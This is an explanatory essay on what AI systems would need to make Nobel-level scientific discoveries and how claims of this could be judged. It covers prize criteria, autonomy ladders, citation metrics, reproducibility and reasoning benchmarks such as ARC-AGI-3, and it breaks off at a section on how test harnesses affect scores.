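# What AI would need to make Nobel-level scientific discoveries, and how to tell whether it can

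## What counts as a Nobel-level discovery, and what is claimed for AI

A Nobel-level discovery is a finding as original, and as important to science and human benefit, as those that win the Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now analyse data, propose experiments and sometimes run them. For about a decade, researchers have argued over whether such a system could make a Nobel-level discovery with little or no human help. Some of the people who build these systems expect one within a few years. Several Nobel laureates doubt it, and one does not expect it to happen in their lifetime.

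### What the science prizes reward

In his 1895 will, Alfred Nobel left most of his estate to fund prizes for those who had "conferred the greatest benefit to humankind" in the preceding year. He wanted to reward the most important discovery or invention in physics, discovery or improvement in chemistry, and discovery in physiology or medicine. The Nobel Foundation's statutes allow older work to win if its significance has only recently become apparent. They also require that experience or expert scrutiny show any winning work to be of outstanding importance. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* (October 2025), Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel chemistry committee, looks for work that is useful, has impact and opens the way to further understanding.

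At most three people may share a prize, and the awarding bodies do not consider work by people who have died. Candidates cannot nominate themselves, so a qualified nominator must propose them in writing. Each awarding body decides whether institutions are eligible, and the peace prize is open to them. An AI system is neither a person nor an institution, so it could not receive a prize under the present rules, however good its work was. It is more useful to ask whether its finding would deserve a prize if a person had made it.

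AI has already figured in two Nobel prizes. In October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the physics prize to John Hopfield, for a network that stores patterns and rebuilds them from damaged copies, and to Geoffrey Hinton, for a method of finding characteristic features in data. Both inventions underlie modern machine learning. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave half the chemistry prize to David Baker for designing proteins by computer, and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures with an AI model, AlphaFold. The five laureates chose the problems and built or used the methods, and no machine made the discoveries for which the academy honoured them. The prizes therefore don't prove that AI can already make Nobel-level discoveries, although people sometimes cite them as proof.

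The science prizes of October 2026 had nothing to do with AI. According to CityNews' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026), they went to work on switching brain cells on and off with light, detecting neutrinos in Antarctic ice, and making one mirror-image form of a molecule rather than the other. This is weak evidence about present AI systems, because the prizes usually come years after the work.

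### Language models, agents and AI scientists

Most current claims concern systems built around a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. The network consists of nodes that hold numbers and connections that training strengthens or weakens. After training on enough text, it can continue almost any passage plausibly, though not always truthfully. *When AI predicts what works, but not why* (People's Daily Online, 2026) opens with a story about Michael Levitt, a Stanford biologist who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He asked a chatbot for four restaurants in Hangzhou, set off on foot, and found that none of them existed.

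Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason in steps. In reasoning training, the model attempts problems, and the developers reinforce the reasoning that ends in correct answers. The trained model then writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps with tools such as code, search or laboratory instruments. Gabe Gomes, a chemist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues built an agent called Coscientist that plans chemical reactions and carries them out on robotic equipment. An AI scientist is an agent, or a group of agents, built to form hypotheses, test them and interpret the results. James Zou's group at Stanford gave one such system a published paper and its RNA data. The system found that certain immune cells in people with COVID-19 are more likely to swell as they die, which the original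 researchers had not explored. Scientific American reported that Zou took this as a sign of agents "beginning to autonomously find new things". However, people had chosen the paper and supplied the data.

Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientist systems. But *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

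### The stages of a discovery

To make a discovery, someone has to choose a question, form a hypothesis, test it, interpret the result, and persuade others that the finding is right and important. Shinya Yamanaka's work on turning ordinary body cells into stem cells followed roughly that order. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) uses it as an example, describing how Yamanaka started with a clear goal, searched biological databases for candidates, and narrowed them by experiment to four proteins that could convert the cells. He published the result in mouse cells in 2006 and in human cells in 2007, and received the Nobel Prize in 2012.

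In the discovery of plastics that conduct electricity, by contrast, the result came before the question. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa noticed the film and worked out how to make it reliably. He, Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger later found the conditions under which the material conducts. The discovery depended heavily on Shirakawa recognizing that a failed experiment was worth investigating.

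Autonomy is the share of the research, from choosing the question to interpreting the result, that a system does without human direction. A claim that "AI made a discovery" can mean that a system did one stage or all of them, and readers can seldom tell which from the headline.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist and the chief executive of Sony AI, proposed the most demanding version of the goal. In 2016 he challenged researchers to build an AI system that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and in a 2021 paper he turned the idea into a programme with a deadline of 2050. The programme's organisers require the system to do the research "fully or highly autonomously".

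Kitano divides the task into two goals. The first is a machine that does research with high autonomy and makes discoveries at scale. The second is a machine that makes strategic choices about what to study and can explain the value, methods, reasoning and social implications of what it finds. He wants a continuous flow of discoveries, not one lucky discovery, and he uses the prize as a symbol of the level he has in mind. He would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry that it might be unclear who or what a potential recipient was.

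Kitano's account of the route there helps place present systems. AI starts as a tool for isolated jobs such as sorting images. The next stage is machines like the robot scientists Adam and Eve. Adam looked for the unidentified genes behind "orphan" enzymes in yeast. Eve screened existing drugs for use against neglected tropical diseases and found an anti-cancer compound that was a candidate against malaria. Both ran experiments by themselves, but Kitano called them automated rather than autonomous, because people had designed the problem and the procedure in detail. A semi-autonomous system would take an instruction such as "find a way to turn cell type X into cell type Y" and work out the method. An autonomous one would also decide what to investigate.

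Even Kitano acknowledged that complete autonomy may be impossible, since the owner's intentions will influence how the system runs. That leaves any future claim open to dispute, because "highly autonomous" has no agreed threshold.

Kitano also proposed that machines generate and test as many hypotheses as possible, without first picking the ones that look important as human scientists do. He argued that a great discovery may lie beyond a string of dull ones. He cited games as a precedent, since massive computation and learning beat the best players at chess and Go, although early AI researchers had thought that brute force could never master chess. He also listed ways in which science differs from these games. The space of scientific hypotheses is open-ended, whereas Go has a finite number of possible positions, about 10¹⁷⁰. Scientific data are often inexact, unlike game records, and checking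 a hypothesis usually takes an experiment.

The difficulty of checking candidates may be the most serious of these. Zitnik pointed out that generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates has improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, because a computer can verify each candidate with negligible effort. In biomedicine every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so success in mathematics is a poor guide to how soon the same approach will produce a medicine.

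### Who expects what, and by when

Ross King of the University of Cambridge, an organiser of the challenge, said in the feature of October 2025 that it was "almost certain" AI systems would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the open question was whether it would take 10 years or 50. Sam Rodriques, chief executive of the San Francisco research laboratory FutureHouse, expects AI systems to ask their own questions, run their own experiments and make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest". He thinks the discovery is most likely to come in materials science or in research on diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's. FutureHouse is trying to build such systems, so he has inside knowledge but also a stake in the answer.

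Two laureates who spoke at the Lindau Nobel meeting in summer 2026 were nearly as hopeful. Levitt told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that AI had risen in about a year from the level of a junior research assistant to that of a colleague, and that robots would do all experiments within 10 years. Craig Mello, who won the medicine prize in 2006, thought AI might eventually run entire research programmes without human input, particularly if installed in a robot. Levitt went further in Beijing that October. He predicted that by 2056 a young scientist with AI agents might do in one year what took Levitt's generation a lifetime, and added that this might be too cautious (凤凰网, *诺奖得主：AI将抹平科学家年龄差距*, 2026).

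Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has made the prediction with the nearest deadline. In a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026, he predicted that an AI system would work with humans to make a Nobel-level discovery within 12 months, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. Mediafax's *Risc existențial. Anthropic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea depăși oamenii* reported the same lecture with "could" instead of "will". In October, introducing a lecture to the International Monetary Fund, Clark (2026) described AI in *Import AI 477* as starting to work at the frontier of human science, "sometimes autonomously".

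These forecasts differ a lot in what AI would have to do for them to come true. Clark's Oxford prediction would be met by a collaboration between AI and people, even if people did the decisive part. Levitt expects robots to do the pipetting while graduate students design the experiments, and he still pictures a human scientist in 2056. Only King and Rodriques, and more tentatively Mello, foresee something close to what Kitano asked for.

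Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, accepts that AI can accelerate science but regards talk of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists as hype. He argues that people work out basic principles partly from living in the world, while AI systems learn about it only through data. Some researchers hope to narrow that gap by combining AI with robots.

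Duncan Haldane, who shared the 2016 physics prize, raised a related objection at a summit in Dubai in early 2026, telling Kumar (2026), in *Nobel laureates in Dubai*, that language models are "basically just telling you about stuff that's already known". Roger Kornberg, the 2006 chemistry laureate, agreed that existing knowledge limits AI. This conclusion seems hasty, because human researchers also start from published work and learn something new when an experiment produces a result nobody had recorded. The objection is therefore much weaker against an AI scientist with a laboratory, though it is strong against a chatbot on its own.

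Haldane's other point, that the best discoveries are often accidents, is harder to answer. Walter Gilbert, who shared the 1980 chemistry prize, similarly told Grove that big discoveries happen when an experiment turns up something outside the hypothesis. Kitano has a partial answer. He interprets Shirakawa's botched experiment as a random search outside the normal range, and a machine could search there on purpose, for instance by trying concentrations that differ from the usual value by a factor of a thousand. This would produce more odd films, but someone would still have to notice that one of them mattered.

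Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, is a sceptic even though AI has worked very well for him. His team gave ChatGPT a page and a half about the team's work on crystal chemistry. Most of the suggestions were obvious, but the team would never have thought of a few of them, and within three rounds of experiments it had made a more crystalline material than anyone had reported before. He does not expect AI to matter more than the humans involved in prizewinning research: "That won't happen in my lifetime." He and Stefan Hell, a 2014 chemistry laureate, both think the hard part is judging which questions and results are worth having. Yaghi's prediction is compatible with Clark's view about collaboration, since humans could do most of the work in a joint discovery.

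Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming*, a newsletter essay from late October 2026, makes an economic case for optimism. It argues that if an agent can do a researcher's job, the supply of researchers depends only on chips and data centres. The argument depends entirely on whether agents can do that job, and the essay calls the results so far "very minor, preliminary efforts".

### The two capabilities said to be missing

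Two shortcomings recur in these doubts. The first is a lack of holistic understanding, meaning a single consistent grasp of how the parts of a problem fit together that can be used to answer new questions about it. Scientific American described an AI model that could predict how a planet orbits its star but could not reproduce the laws of physics behind the orbit. King, though confident that AI will eventually make Nobel-level discoveries, said of a present-day language model that "It doesn't even know what it's doing is science."

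The other is general reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, not only those resembling the training data. Kornberg's worry about existing knowledge is fundamentally about this ability. Yolanda Gil, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, stresses one part of it, meta-reasoning, in which a system evaluates and adjusts its own reasoning. Such a system could judge which experiment would be most informative and revise a theory when the results contradicted it. Gil thinks that language models have drawn attention away from research on such abilities, and that Nobel-worthy discoveries will stay distant if this continues.

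Neither capability is easy to define or measure. An examiner sees only answers, and a correct answer can come from understanding the problem, from memory, or from a shortcut that happens to work on the questions asked. Models train on so much text that outsiders can rarely be sure a problem is new to a model. Both capabilities also come in degrees, and nobody has established how much of either a major discovery requires. Participants in the Nobel Turing Challenge still debate whether an AI scientist would need to be as knowledgeable and adaptable as a human being. Adam was neither, but it still tested hypotheses about yeast. Kitano thinks machines may make discoveries through a different process than humans do. If so, a system might fail a test of human-style understanding and still find something important.

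## Turning "Nobel-level" into criteria that can be checked

"Nobel-level discovery" can refer to achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge asks for a system that works with little or no human direction. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of research agents, proposes a "Nobel-Turing Test" that a "hybrid human-agent team" could also pass. Suppose a chemist and an agent make a prizeworthy discovery together, with the chemist choosing the questions and throwing out the agent's bad ideas. The team would pass the Nobel-Turing Test, but the agent would fail Kitano's challenge because it relied on the chemist's direction.

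Anyone judging a claim should therefore set the criteria before looking at the results. Otherwise the claimant can choose whichever criteria the results meet. The criteria should cover how important the finding is, what kind of originality it shows, how autonomous the system was, and how many attempts the success took. These vary independently, so a very important finding can be poor evidence about the system that produced it.

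### Importance

Scientific American reported three criteria from Bengt Nordén: usefulness, impact and opening a door to further understanding. A judge can look for evidence of each. If a finding is useful, people outside the original laboratory rely on it, for example to treat patients or make materials. It has had an impact if other researchers have changed what they do because of it, and it has opened a door if they are working on questions that nobody could have asked before.

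The three criteria need not carry equal weight in every case. Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz shared in the 2019 physics prize for finding, in 1995, the first planet known to orbit a star like the Sun. The planet has no practical use, but it was as big as Jupiter and far too close to its star to fit the accepted theory of how planets form, so astronomers had to revise the theory.

A finding also has to be right, and one laboratory's result is not enough to show that. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under the same conditions, and reproducible if it still holds when the operator, laboratory or instrument changes. When two teams used the robot scientist Eve to test published claims about breast cancer cells, they found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements, but evidence that the result held under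 changed conditions for only 22. Automation does not remove the problem, because a robot can repeat the same mistake very precisely.

The Nobel committees' own solution is to wait. According to Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* (2023), almost half of laureates wait more than 20 years, and the average wait has nearly doubled in 60 years. In the decade before the article, the average was 30 years in chemistry and 26 in physiology or medicine. The share of physics prizes awarded more than 20 years after the discovery rose from about 11% before 1940 to 60% since 1985. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) found the wait growing in all three sciences, fastest in physics. But some waits are much shorter or longer than average. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier won the chemistry prize eight years after developing CRISPR–Cas9 gene editing. According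 to Scientific American's *Hidden Patterns Show Nobel Prize Science Trends*, Syukuro Manabe shared the 2021 physics prize for climate modelling he had done in the 1960s.

Surprising discoveries take longer to win a Nobel Prize. Schindler (2025), in *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, studied the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024 and measured the time from first observation to prize. The median was 7 years when theory had predicted the phenomenon and 20 when nobody had expected it. He attributes the difference to doubt about what scientists had observed in the surprising cases. For example, many astronomers at first suspected that Mayor and Queloz had seen a pulsating star or star spots rather than a planet.

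At the recent average delay, a prizeworthy chemical discovery made by an AI system in 2026 would not be recognized until about 2056, six years after Kitano's deadline for the whole challenge. That is too long to wait to judge a claim, so people look for earlier signs of importance.

### Citations and the disruption index

The simplest early sign is the number of later papers that cite the work, but it is a weak guide to prizes. In 1925 James Franck and Gustav Hertz won the physics prize for experiments they had done more than ten years earlier. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) points out that the 16 nominees that year who never won included Arnold Sommerfeld and Paul Langevin, both extremely well known for decades and nominated several times. A prize also raises a scientist's standing, which brings more citations, so a high count after the award is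 partly an effect of it. Missing a prize doesn't show that a discovery fell short, because each committee can honour only a few people a year.

Some researchers use citations differently, to ask whether a work displaced what came before it. The disruption index, or CD index, sorts later papers into three groups. Let A be the number that cite the work but none of its references, B the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and C the number that cite its references but not the work itself. Then

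CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C).

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is 1 if every later paper cites the work but none of its references, which suggests that the work replaced them. It is −1 if every later paper cites both the work and at least one of its references, which suggests that the work strengthened an existing line of research. If 60 papers cite only the work, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 20) / 100, or 0.4.

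Its reliability is in dispute, partly because of bad data. If a database has no record of a paper's references, B and C are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score. *Dimensions* (2023) counted 13 million publications that were listed without references in one large database, mainly because the database had never received them. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) found that 98% of the papers scoring exactly 1 over a ten-year window had no recorded references, and concluded that these papers were driving an apparent decline in how disruptive science is.

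Researchers who use the index address this by excluding papers with too few references or citations. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025) requires at least one of each and provides scores for 49 million journal articles so that others can check them. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023), a review, describes a stricter practice of requiring, for instance, ten of each.

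The second objection concerns the formula, so cleaner data would not settle it. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that the index drifts towards zero as reference lists grow longer, regardless of any change in science itself. More papers then cite any given older source, so C grows without limit while the top of the fraction stays bounded. In the example above, 300 further papers citing only the references would cut the score from 0.4 to 0.1, even if opinions of the work had not changed. One remedy is to leave C out, which gives the original example a score of 0.5. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) regards several such versions as equally defensible at first sight. Nobody knows how well any of them separates real intellectual influence from noise, because nobody knows which citations record such influence.

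A score near 1 therefore doesn't prove a breakthrough, and the index is of almost no use for a recent claim. The review recommends waiting at least three years after publication, and adds that even this may be too short for articles that keep collecting citations. *Measuring the Potential of Scientific Literature* (2025) instead uses Nobel-winning papers as known breakthroughs for developing a network measure, but it can be hard to tell which papers a given prize was awarded for. For a finding made last month, the better evidence is an independent replication and the opinion of specialists who have no stake in the system and who give their reasons under each of Nordén's headings. Such an opinion is provisional, so it could justify calling the finding a strong candidate, but not an established Nobel-level discovery.

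### Originality

The Nobel committees reward several kinds of originality, including solving a known problem, revealing an unknown phenomenon, and replacing the framework in which scientists ask their questions. Schindler counted 71 separate achievements in the physics prize citations. Of these, 33 were discoveries of a new kind of thing or a new property, 27 were instruments or techniques, 10 were general contributions to theory, and one was a model. Among the 33 discoveries, 14 confirmed something theorists had predicted, such as the Higgs boson, and 19 were surprises. Nobel-level originality therefore doesn't require a scientific revolution, and requiring one of an AI system would set a higher standard than the committees apply to people.

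An unexpected observation isn't yet a discovery, though. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen in 1774, but believed until his death that it was air with its phlogiston removed, a substance that does not exist. Antoine Lavoisier recognised the gas as a new substance. Schindler argues that discovering a new kind of thing takes both finding it and recognising what it is, and the prizes fit his view. The committee gave the prize before anyone had correctly explained what the discoverers had seen in only one of the 33 cases, superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures. An AI system that flags a strange signal in telescope data has therefore done Priestley's part at most. If an astronomer then works out what the signal is, the two share credit for the discovery.

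Replacing a framework is different again, because it requires a concept missing from the existing data. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in London in the mid-nineteenth century. Farr found that the deaths fell steadily with height above the Thames, and attributed this to bad air in low places. The pattern was real, but the cause was dirty river water. A modern learning system with Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well, but Djajadikerta argues that it could not have arrived at a waterborne microbe, because no one had recorded such a thing.

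He makes a similar point about GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023. Most came from swapping elements within structure types that chemists already knew. A large number of new structures can therefore involve less originality than one new idea, so a judge should ask which kind of originality a claimant means before giving weight to the number.

### Autonomy

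King sets out a ladder of six levels for the share of scientific work that a system does on its own.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carries out the calculations or searches someone requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1 | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing a data set | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
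| 2 | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Run the programme and step in repeatedly to select and approve |
| 3 | Chooses and runs experiments and learns from them, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the permitted actions and the limits |
| 4 | Forms its own sub-questions and runs a research programme in a broad field | Set the overall goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
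| 5 | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery process |

The ladder clears up some disputes that are about wording. King, who led the work on the robot scientist Adam, describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. Kitano called Adam automated, not autonomous. Both accept that Adam chose and ran its own experiments on a question that people had set, which matches level 3. A system would have to reach or come close to level 5 to meet Kitano's challenge, whereas a joint discovery of the kind Jack Clark predicted could happen at level 2.

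A high level does not guarantee good science. King notes that a level 3 system might make an important discovery while a level 5 system produced trivial or incorrect work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), from Google DeepMind, likewise suggests separate scales for the significance of a mathematical result and for the AI's contribution to it. The team placed none of its own results in the top two of the paper's five levels of significance.

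Other ladders emphasize things that King's does not. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) takes into account who has the authority to accept a result as valid. It places The AI Scientist, a system that goes from an idea to a finished machine-learning paper, only at the third of its five levels, because people still decide whether the work is sound. A judge should check whether a system can identify its own sound results. If it produces a hundred papers but cannot identify the three that are sound, its readers still have to do much of the research.

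Autonomy can also differ between stages of a project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, rates how independently AI worked on each part of the model's development, on a scale of one to five. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms sat at level 2 and never rose above 3. The developers assigned these ratings themselves, and the work was engineering rather than scientific discovery, but the differences suggest that an average could mislead. A system that ran every experiment unaided could average out as "highly autonomous" even if a person had supplied the key idea. It is safer to rate each stage of the discovery separately, from choosing the question to interpreting the result.

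### One success or a repeatable ability

The claim that an AI system can make discoveries, unlike the claim that it has made one, is about what will probably happen the next time it tries. A single success supports that claim only if the judge knows how many attempts there were.

A developer who announces one success without reporting the failures could have a system that succeeds often or one that almost never does. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 63% for a million attempts with a one-in-a-million chance each, and 65% for ten attempts with a one-in-ten chance each. The first system is nearly useless to anyone who can make only a few attempts, while the second would be more productive than any scientist in history.

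Real attempts are seldom independent. King points out that models trained on similar literature may repeat the same consensus and the same errors, so a million runs could contain far fewer than a million different ideas. The formula is therefore a rough guide, but the number of runs should still be included.

Large numbers of attempts also produce large numbers of false positives. If a system generates a million hypotheses, one of them true and important, and a test wrongly passes one false hypothesis in a thousand, about a thousand false hypotheses will pass along with the true one. If a human expert then has to pick out the true one, the system is less autonomous than the headline claim. Kitano's plan to generate as many hypotheses as possible has this problem except in fields where a computer can do the checking, such as parts of mathematics.

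Even an honest count can be hard to interpret. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's Gemini model on 700 conjectures listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's problems. An automatic check narrowed down the answers, and human experts evaluated those that remained. The project addressed 13 of the problems. In 5 cases Gemini seemed to have found a new solution, and in the other 8 it found one that was already published. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains why this isn't a success rate of 13 in 700: the 13 mix solving a problem with finding a published solution, and no one had confirmed that all 700 were really open. Still, the team published both numbers, so outsiders can dispute them. Most announcements of AI discoveries would be easier to assess if they also reported how many problems were attempted and how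 many were addressed.

A developer can do better by declaring in advance which problems the system will attempt, how many runs it gets, and who picks the winners. King recommends testing systems on unsolved problems, keeping a complete record of what the machine contributed, and then checking the result with an independent experiment or proof. The Einstein Test, in which a model whose knowledge stops at a certain date tries to make a later discovery, also needs a pass rule set in advance.

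### AlphaFold as a test of the criteria

AlphaFold, the AI system people most often mention alongside the Nobel Prize, shows why the criteria have to stay separate. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment, using X-rays, magnetic resonance or electron microscopes, is slow. AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence alone.

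The evidence that AlphaFold 2 works is unusually good. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 on the contest's main measure, which reflects how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. Scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. John Jumper and his colleagues reported in *Nature* the following year that the median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. Because the structures were unpublished, the system could not have memorised them. The median also covers all the proteins, so the developers could not pick out their best predictions.

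AlphaFold ranks about as high as anything can on importance. It is useful to biologists who need a protein's structure and cannot spend months finding one. Its impact shows in a public database that, according to King, holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. It has also led to new work, with later versions predicting how proteins interact with DNA, drugs and other molecules. The academy gave Hassabis and Jumper their share of the prize only four years after the contest.

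AlphaFold's originality is more ordinary. Biologists had posed the problem decades earlier, and AlphaFold solved it without changing the questions they ask about proteins. The method was new, but it was people who invented it. By Schindler's count, instruments and techniques made up 38% of the achievements honoured in physics, and AlphaFold looks most like a prizewinning instrument.

It scores low on autonomy. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, observes that people framed the problem and chose its architecture and training objective. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, puts it in the first of four classes of scientific AI, specialised systems for well-defined tasks. It fits level 1 on King's ladder because it performs one bounded task and does not choose a question, design an experiment or revise a theory when a prediction fails.

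AlphaFold has repeated its success at predicting protein structures on a huge range of proteins, though less reliably on some than on others. But it has no record of making discoveries, because it has never picked a new problem and solved it.

### Judging the result alone

Some people would judge a discovery only by what it is, regardless of how autonomously the AI worked or how many attempts it made. Referees don't ask how many of an author's earlier ideas failed, and patients don't care who thought of a cure. Recent practice supports this view. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, held the result to the same standard as human work. As *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts, he wrote that if a human had submitted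 it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation.

This is the right approach for deciding whether a *finding* is Nobel-level. A cure for Alzheimer's disease should not count for less because a machine found it on the millionth attempt. But when people say an AI has made a Nobel-level discovery, they usually mean to claim something about the *system*: that it can replace researchers, deserves investment, or will soon do the same in other fields. The finding alone is not enough to judge those claims, because a referee can't tell from reading a paper whether the system worked alone or its operators rejected 500 bad drafts and suggested the key step.

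Jeannot worries instead that AI systems may produce theories that predict accurately but that no human can follow. He compares them to the moves of chess engines, which grandmasters trust because the engine wins. People who could not follow a theory would find it harder to spot its errors or apply its ideas in other fields, so it would open up less new work and rate lower on Nordén's third criterion. This worry matters little for a proof that mathematicians can read and check, and more for a black-box predictor. Accepting it means counting a usable explanation as part of the result, but does not require counting autonomy towards the quality of a discovery.

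Developers need to publish only the result to get credit for it, but to get credit for the system they also have to release the instructions they gave it, the failed runs, and a list of the points at which people stepped in. No one can audit the human help without these records.

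## Measuring general reasoning: exams, puzzles and invented worlds

A test of general reasoning must use problems that are new to the system. Some examiners commission unpublished questions from experts. Others invent games without instructions or simulate worlds whose laws differ from ours. The simulated worlds come closest to research because the system has to run experiments to get any data.

### Exams with known answers

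Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by specialists for the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Each question has a short, definite answer. To keep the exam hard, the organisers rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. A high score shows wide expert knowledge and some skill in applying it, but not that a system can discover anything new, because someone already knew every answer.

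The selection method also favoured questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question looks hard. Suppose experts submit 10,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong official answers, and the models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter then keeps 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 500 faulty ones, so about a third of the finished exam is faulty. In 2025 FutureHouse, Sam Rodriques's laboratory, checked the real exam's chemistry and biology questions and found published evidence against the official answers to about 29% of them. A system with perfect knowledge would score well below 100% on those questions, and a gap of a few points between two strong models would mean little.

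FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, is a set of new mathematics problems, so a system can't recall the solutions. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. A program checks only the final answer, usually a number or another definite object, so a system can get credit for guessing a pattern it could not prove. Outsiders criticised the arrangement with OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark and could see many of the problems.

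The strongest models can reportedly solve problems that no one had solved before. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem. If that is right, exams with known answers can still identify weak models but can't measure the full ability of the strongest ones.

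Newer benchmarks test whether agents can carry out tasks rather than answer questions. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, tests them on scientific research tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, in November 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. These scores are high for realistic work, but the examiners still chose each task and decided in advance what counted as success.

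Average scores also don't show how often a system gets the same problem right. In late 2025 The Decoder reported on a benchmark of research problems by Zhu and colleagues. Accuracy dropped sharply when they counted only the problems a model solved at least four times out of five. A model that can solve a problem may still fail this test. If it has an even chance on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least four times in five is 6/32, or 19%. Newer models may be more consistent. But Zhu and colleagues also found that wrong answers often looked convincing and took an expert's time to catch, so an unreliable system could take up more of a laboratory's time than it saved.

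### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out what the problem is before solving it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. At each turn the player can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and then sees what has changed. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

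The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that book knowledge would not help. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that one thing can be inside another, and that some objects act with a purpose. The foundation has made 25 games public for demonstration and keeps another 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less.

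The foundation claims that humans can solve 100% of the games. It gave each game to ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. Some ordinary people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of play that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

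The score rewards solving a level in few actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the level score is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)².

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 actions scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 actions scores 1%. The foundation limits the credit for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

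To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. A system that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at the slowest pace allowed, would score about 0.3%. The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it had barely got past the introductory levels.

Scores stayed at that level through the next few models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% and solved five games no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same standard conditions and 99.9% under different ones.

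### One model, two scores

A harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Astra's two scores came from harnesses that differed mainly in the memory they gave the model.

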